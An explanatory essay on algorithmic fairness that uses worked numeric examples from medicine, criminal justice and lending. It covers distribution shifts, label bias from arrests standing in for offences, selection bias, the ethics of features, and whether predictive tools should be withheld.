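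In a label shift, a condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) mentions Alzheimer's disease, for which age is a risk factor. Suppose 10% of younger patients and 40% of older patients have the disease. At any age, a brain scan shows a sign in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. A model that flags the sign has a false positive rate of 0.10 and a false negative rate of 0.20 in both age groups. But 84% of the older patients it flags have the disease, compared with only 47% of the younger ones. A model that also used age to minimise mistakes would therefore stop flagging younger patients. Their error rate would fall from 0.11 to 0.10, but the model would miss every case among them. A clinic that considered a missed case worse than a false alarm would need to flag patients at a lower probability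 of disease.

Pfohl and colleagues check two conditions for each shift. Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Separation, which is equalized odds applied to scores, requires that people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. The table shows which of these conditions an optimal model is guaranteed to meet.

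| Shift | Sufficiency, group not used | Sufficiency, group used | Separation, group not used | Separation, group used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Groups A and B fit the definition of an outcome shift, since half of each group has each value of $x$ but the risks differ. They also fit what Pfohl and colleagues call a presentation shift, where a condition is equally common in both groups but shows up differently. In A, 90% of positive people have $x=1$, compared with 70% in B. A developer can't determine from the counts which description is right.

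This matters because only some presentation shifts are objectionable. Jones and colleagues give an example in which breast cancer looks different in men and women because of natural differences in breast density. In another, clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. A model can rightly learn the first difference, but the second comes from a policy that someone could change. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the pattern would persist in an unbiased setting, and answering that takes medical and ethical knowledge.

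### Comparing like with like

Instead of comparing groups' raw performance, Pfohl and colleagues propose first adjusting for a variable $V$ that might explain the difference. The evaluator reweights the whole population so that $V$ is distributed as it is in group $a$, measures average performance $M_a$ in this weighted population, and subtracts it from the group's actual performance:

$$T_a = E[m(Y,R) \mid A=a] - M_a,$$

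where $m$ is the performance measure. If $T_a$ is zero, differences in $V$ account for the group's performance. In the surgical example, rules based on kidney function have an error of 0.10 among patients with normal function and 0.40 among the rest. Weighting the population to have equal numbers of both gives $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.25$, which is exactly the second group's error. For equally large groups A and B, adjusting for $x$ changes nothing because its distribution is already the same. The population error stays at 0.20, so $T_B$ is 0.10 and something other than $x$ must explain the gap.

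Simulations with 50,000 training cases generally agreed with the theory. Pfohl and colleagues then predicted two outcomes from Californian census records and compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. For income above $50,000, the recorded features explained much of the difference, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions only slightly. For enrolment in public health insurance, the features generally did not explain the difference, and adding race and ethnicity to the predictions improved them for nearly every group.

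A model can be poor even when weighting leaves no gap between the groups. If the hospital's rule flagged nobody, its errors would be 0.20 and 0.35, and weighting by kidney function would still explain the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also assume that the labels are right, that the sample represents the people the model will be used on, and that accurate prediction benefits every group. They warn against taking any of these assumptions for granted.

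### Arrests instead of offences

A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its data record who was arrested again. Suppose 1,000 defendants live in a lightly policed area and 1,000 in a heavily policed one. In each group, half have $x=0$ and a 20% chance of reoffending, and half have $x=1$ and an 80% chance. Police arrest 50% of reoffenders in the first area and 90% in the second, and they arrest nobody who does not reoffend.

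At $x=1$, the chance of a new arrest is therefore 40% in the lightly policed area and 72% in the heavily policed one. When area is an input, the model that best predicts arrests flags nobody in the first area and everyone with $x=1$ in the second. The table compares it with the best model without that input, which flags everyone with $x=1$ in both areas.

| Model | Area | Error measured by arrests | Error measured by offences | Flagged people who would not reoffend |
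|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses area | Lightly policed | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uses area | Heavily policed | 0.23 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Ignores area | Lightly policed | 0.35 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Ignores area | Heavily policed | 0.23 | 0.20 | 100 |

When error is measured by arrests, the first model is optimal for both groups, and its errors are nearly equal. An auditor who applied minimax fairness, minimax regret or the equal-error requirement to these data would prefer it to the second. Yet it applies different standards to the two groups. The 100 harmless people it flags in the heavily policed area can complain that the court releases equally risky people from the other area, even though their own group's error is at its optimum by either measure. A model that ignored the area would still flag them, but it would apply the same standard to both groups and identify 400 reoffenders whom the first model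 misses.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version of this. A model does at least as well on the true outcome without a feature if the feature helps predict the recorded label but, among people who are otherwise alike, the scores it produces do not rise with the true outcome. Their main example is stronger than the one above. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to get the same record there. Using the area then raises the score of the person who is less likely to offend. They also tested models on 25,918 real felony cases, but had to simulate the offences, so that result depends on how large an effect they assume area has on behaviour.

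In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this bias by calculating four risk scores for people arrested in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people with similar arrest records. The researchers then used national surveys to estimate the offences that had not led to arrest. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points.

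The bias does not always run in that direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents known to the police in 16 states. Police arrested White and Black offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with a larger share of Black offenders. A developer who lowered every Black defendant's score to offset biased policing could make some predictions of violence worse.

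Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that mismeasured errors also distort estimates of how much accuracy is lost to fairness constraints. A constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests may not make it worse at predicting crime. In the table above, for example, ignoring the area raises average error from 0.24 to 0.29 when measured by arrests but lowers it from 0.35 to 0.20 when measured by offences. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also note that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. Without such data, it is hard to show that a constrained model predicts offending better.

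One response is to model how offences turn into arrests. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) reports that this removes the link between prediction errors and neighbourhood, provided the developer specifies the process correctly. Medical labels need similar scrutiny. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others.

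### People who never reach the data

Correct labels can still mislead if some people are less likely to be in the data. Jones and colleagues give the example of skin-cancer records from dermatology clinics, which include only patients who can get to a clinic. If access differs by race, the apparent frequency of the disease may differ too.

One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations has numbers that fit such a case. People without the outcome enter the data 80% of the time. People with it enter 50% of the time in one group and 25% of the time in the other. Someone whose true risk is 50% would then appear to have a risk of

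$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.38$$

in the first group and 0.24 in the second. A model could fit these data perfectly and still understate everyone's risk, especially the second group's. If the chance of entering the data depended only on the recorded features and the group, the best model that used both would remain correct for everybody. If it depended only on the outcome, the scores would be wrong by the same amount in each group. The serious trouble comes when it depends on the outcome together with the group or the features, and the data alone do not reveal whether it does.

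Lenders create a similar problem themselves, because they see repayment only from people they lend to. *Don't Throw it Away!*, a 2022 paper, calls this the selective labels problem. It describes the usual correction, which gives more weight to people in the data who were unlikely to be included. When the chance of being included is very small, a few people get most of the weight and the estimates become unstable.

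### Who chose the features?

A group's optimum also depends on what someone chose to measure. If a camera's designers set it up for light skin, its pictures may hold less information about dark-skinned faces, and even the best model trained on those pictures will make more mistakes on those faces. People with dark skin can still object to the camera, even though the developer trained the model well.

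Features can also be accurate and informative for objectionable reasons. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose asking whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Camera footage of a crime would still be informative, but past crime rates in a neighbourhood often would not be if segregation and lack of investment explain why crime is concentrated there. Loi and colleagues advise more caution about punishing or restricting people based on evidence that fails this test.

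Their medical cases show why it matters how a prediction is used. Suppose a drug works less well in patients with diabetes, which is more common in poor communities. The drug would work less well in these patients even in a just society, so a hospital may consider this when the drug is scarce. Now suppose the drug fails in patients without stable housing because they miss appointments or can't store it. A correct prediction of this failure gives the hospital a reason to arrange transport or storage, which could make the prediction false, but no good reason to refuse these patients treatment.

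The test requires a judgement about a hypothetical world that nobody has observed. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and it often is for footage or postcodes. The test is much harder to apply to a criminal record, which may predict new offences because of a person's habits, unjust circumstances or both.

### Predictive justice

Brian Hedden's coin example suggested that a group can have a higher error without being treated unfairly. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that real societies differ from this example. Under their principle, a model can be just only if improving its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups would require a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They apply this moral standard to the predictions themselves, separately from the standards for decisions based on them.

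Their argument starts from the empirical claim that measuring devices, censuses and medical research tend to treat advantaged people as the normal case, and therefore describe them better. The resulting predictions help to keep disadvantaged people disadvantaged. Developers should give disadvantaged groups priority, partly to remedy past injustice and partly to avoid adding to it. How serious a failure is depends on how avoidable it was, what caused it and how powerful the organisation behind the model is.

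Unlike minimax fairness, the principle protects the disadvantaged group, which may not be the group with the highest error. It also allows trade-offs but doesn't define when a decline becomes disproportionate. So if D is disadvantaged, two supporters of the principle could disagree about whether to replace model $f$ with the minimax mixture.

Whether the gap between A and B violates the principle depends on what counts as improving performance. If only retraining counts, it doesn't, because no model can do better for B with the present features. But if mistakes in B's records cause its higher error, correcting them would help B without affecting A. Lazar and Stone emphasize avoidable failures, and one of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for darker skin partly because of how cameras work. Both points suggest that correcting the records should count too. B then has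 a complaint if it is a disadvantaged group and someone could correct its records without unreasonable expense or effort.

Lazar and Stone accept that Hedden's algorithm is just, because an innocent statistical pattern explains the whole difference and nothing is at stake. They add that it would start to look unfair if the game were repeated with real benefits and burdens, and more so if the people in one room already suffered from injustice. This weakens any inference from the coin game to the courts, but it doesn't show that the added unfairness lies in the predictions, since the burdens and the earlier injustice could explain it.

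Lazar and Stone argue against judging only the decisions because people often justify a decision by pointing to a prediction, which becomes circular if the prediction was designed to produce that decision. They also fear that developers who adjust predictions to bring about their idea of a just society would bypass democratic choice. They propose testing a model at a range of reasonable cutoffs and leaving the choice among them to whoever has the authority to decide. That is sensible, but choosing a reasonable range already requires a view about which mistakes matter, so it only partly separates the prediction from the decision. It is also hard to say who is wronged by a poor prediction that nobody sees or uses.

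Loi and colleagues object that the principle can't explain why predictive policing seems less fair than cameras when both operate in the same unjust society. Lazar and Stone could reply that the principle states a necessary condition for justice, so two systems can both satisfy it and still differ in other ways.

### Who owes better data?

Lazar and Stone hold that the people who design and deploy models are particularly responsible for predictive justice, and that more powerful organisations bear more responsibility. This is most convincing when the same institution keeps the records, makes the decisions and benefits from them, as a bank often does. A small company that buys a state's arrest records can't correct them, but it can check how well they reflect offending and decline to sell a score that depends on them. The duty to improve the records falls mainly on the state.

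Someone may owe a group better data even if nobody caused the problem. Loi and colleagues say that a hospital may allocate a scarce drug according to genetic differences in how well it works, but that medical researchers still have a duty to develop equally effective treatments for everyone. By the same reasoning, if a disease is harder to detect in one group, a hospital does not wrong that group by using the best available model, but research funders might wrong it by never supporting a better test.

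The law may also impose a duty. According to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), a gap in predictive performance could count as discrimination where EU law applies. The paper adds that measures to help a badly predicted group, such as including more of its members in the training data, need not disadvantage anyone else.

### When to withhold a tool

Until better data are available, the decision maker still has to choose between using the model and doing something else. People might make fewer errors for a group than even the best possible model. Suppose doctors who examine patients in person make mistakes about 25% of them in both A and B. The model, with error rates of 10% for A and 30% for B, improves on the doctors only for A. If the hospital knew this and could still afford the doctors, using the model for B would wrong those patients, even though no better model exists. The hospital could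 use the model for A and keep the doctors for B.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, objecting to all tools that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then use those predictions to make decisions about them. They chose eight important applications from a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and found at least partial evidence that all seven of their objections applied to each. One objection is that the label often differs from what the decision maker cares about. Another is that a good prediction may not reveal which action would help.

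Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score, expecting 15% fewer accidents among teenagers. Neighbourhood and wealth turn out to be strong predictors, so the score shuts out poorer applicants. The developers trained it on speeding violations because accidents are rare, and on older drivers because younger ones had no licence. Families move house to get a better score, and rejected teenagers can't tell what to appeal against. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such tools before using them, whereas at present critics have to prove harm.

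Limits on prediction strengthen their case. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) found that predictions were poor even with a high-quality survey, though it adds that better data and methods may change this. When even the best model barely improves on a guess, using it gives a decision maker little benefit to justify the harm its mistakes do.

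But withholding a tool leaves some other method in place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that simple rules can be crude. Their presumption against prediction is most persuasive when the decision is to detain someone or refuse them a basic service, and when a simple published formula would work about as well. It is weaker for a screening model that finds more cancers in every group than doctors do.

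### The burden of being measured

A duty to collect better data can conflict with the interests of the people it is meant to help. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) warns that efforts to measure disadvantaged groups can justify more surveillance, and that people who know they are being watched may change how they live. Consent solves only part of the problem, because a profile built from some members' data can affect others who never agreed to it.

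More accurate records can also expose people to harm. The court in the earlier example detains anyone with at least an 80% risk of rearrest, and nobody in B reaches that threshold with B's present records. If the court corrected the records, half of B would have a 90% risk, and the court would detain 500 people per 1,000, of whom 50 would not have been rearrested. The public would gain from 450 fewer rearrests, but many members of B would have good reason to refuse a survey that made this possible.

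The case for measuring people is therefore strongest when they stand to gain from it, as with a medical test that leads to treatment, and when most of the effort falls on the institution. Correcting the institution's own clerical mistakes burdens people far less than tracking their movements. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* recommends starting from a community's own needs, which would give its members a say in what to collect and why. If they refuse to be measured, the institution shouldn't take that as permission to keep using a model that serves them badly. It may have to judge them by another method or do without the prediction.
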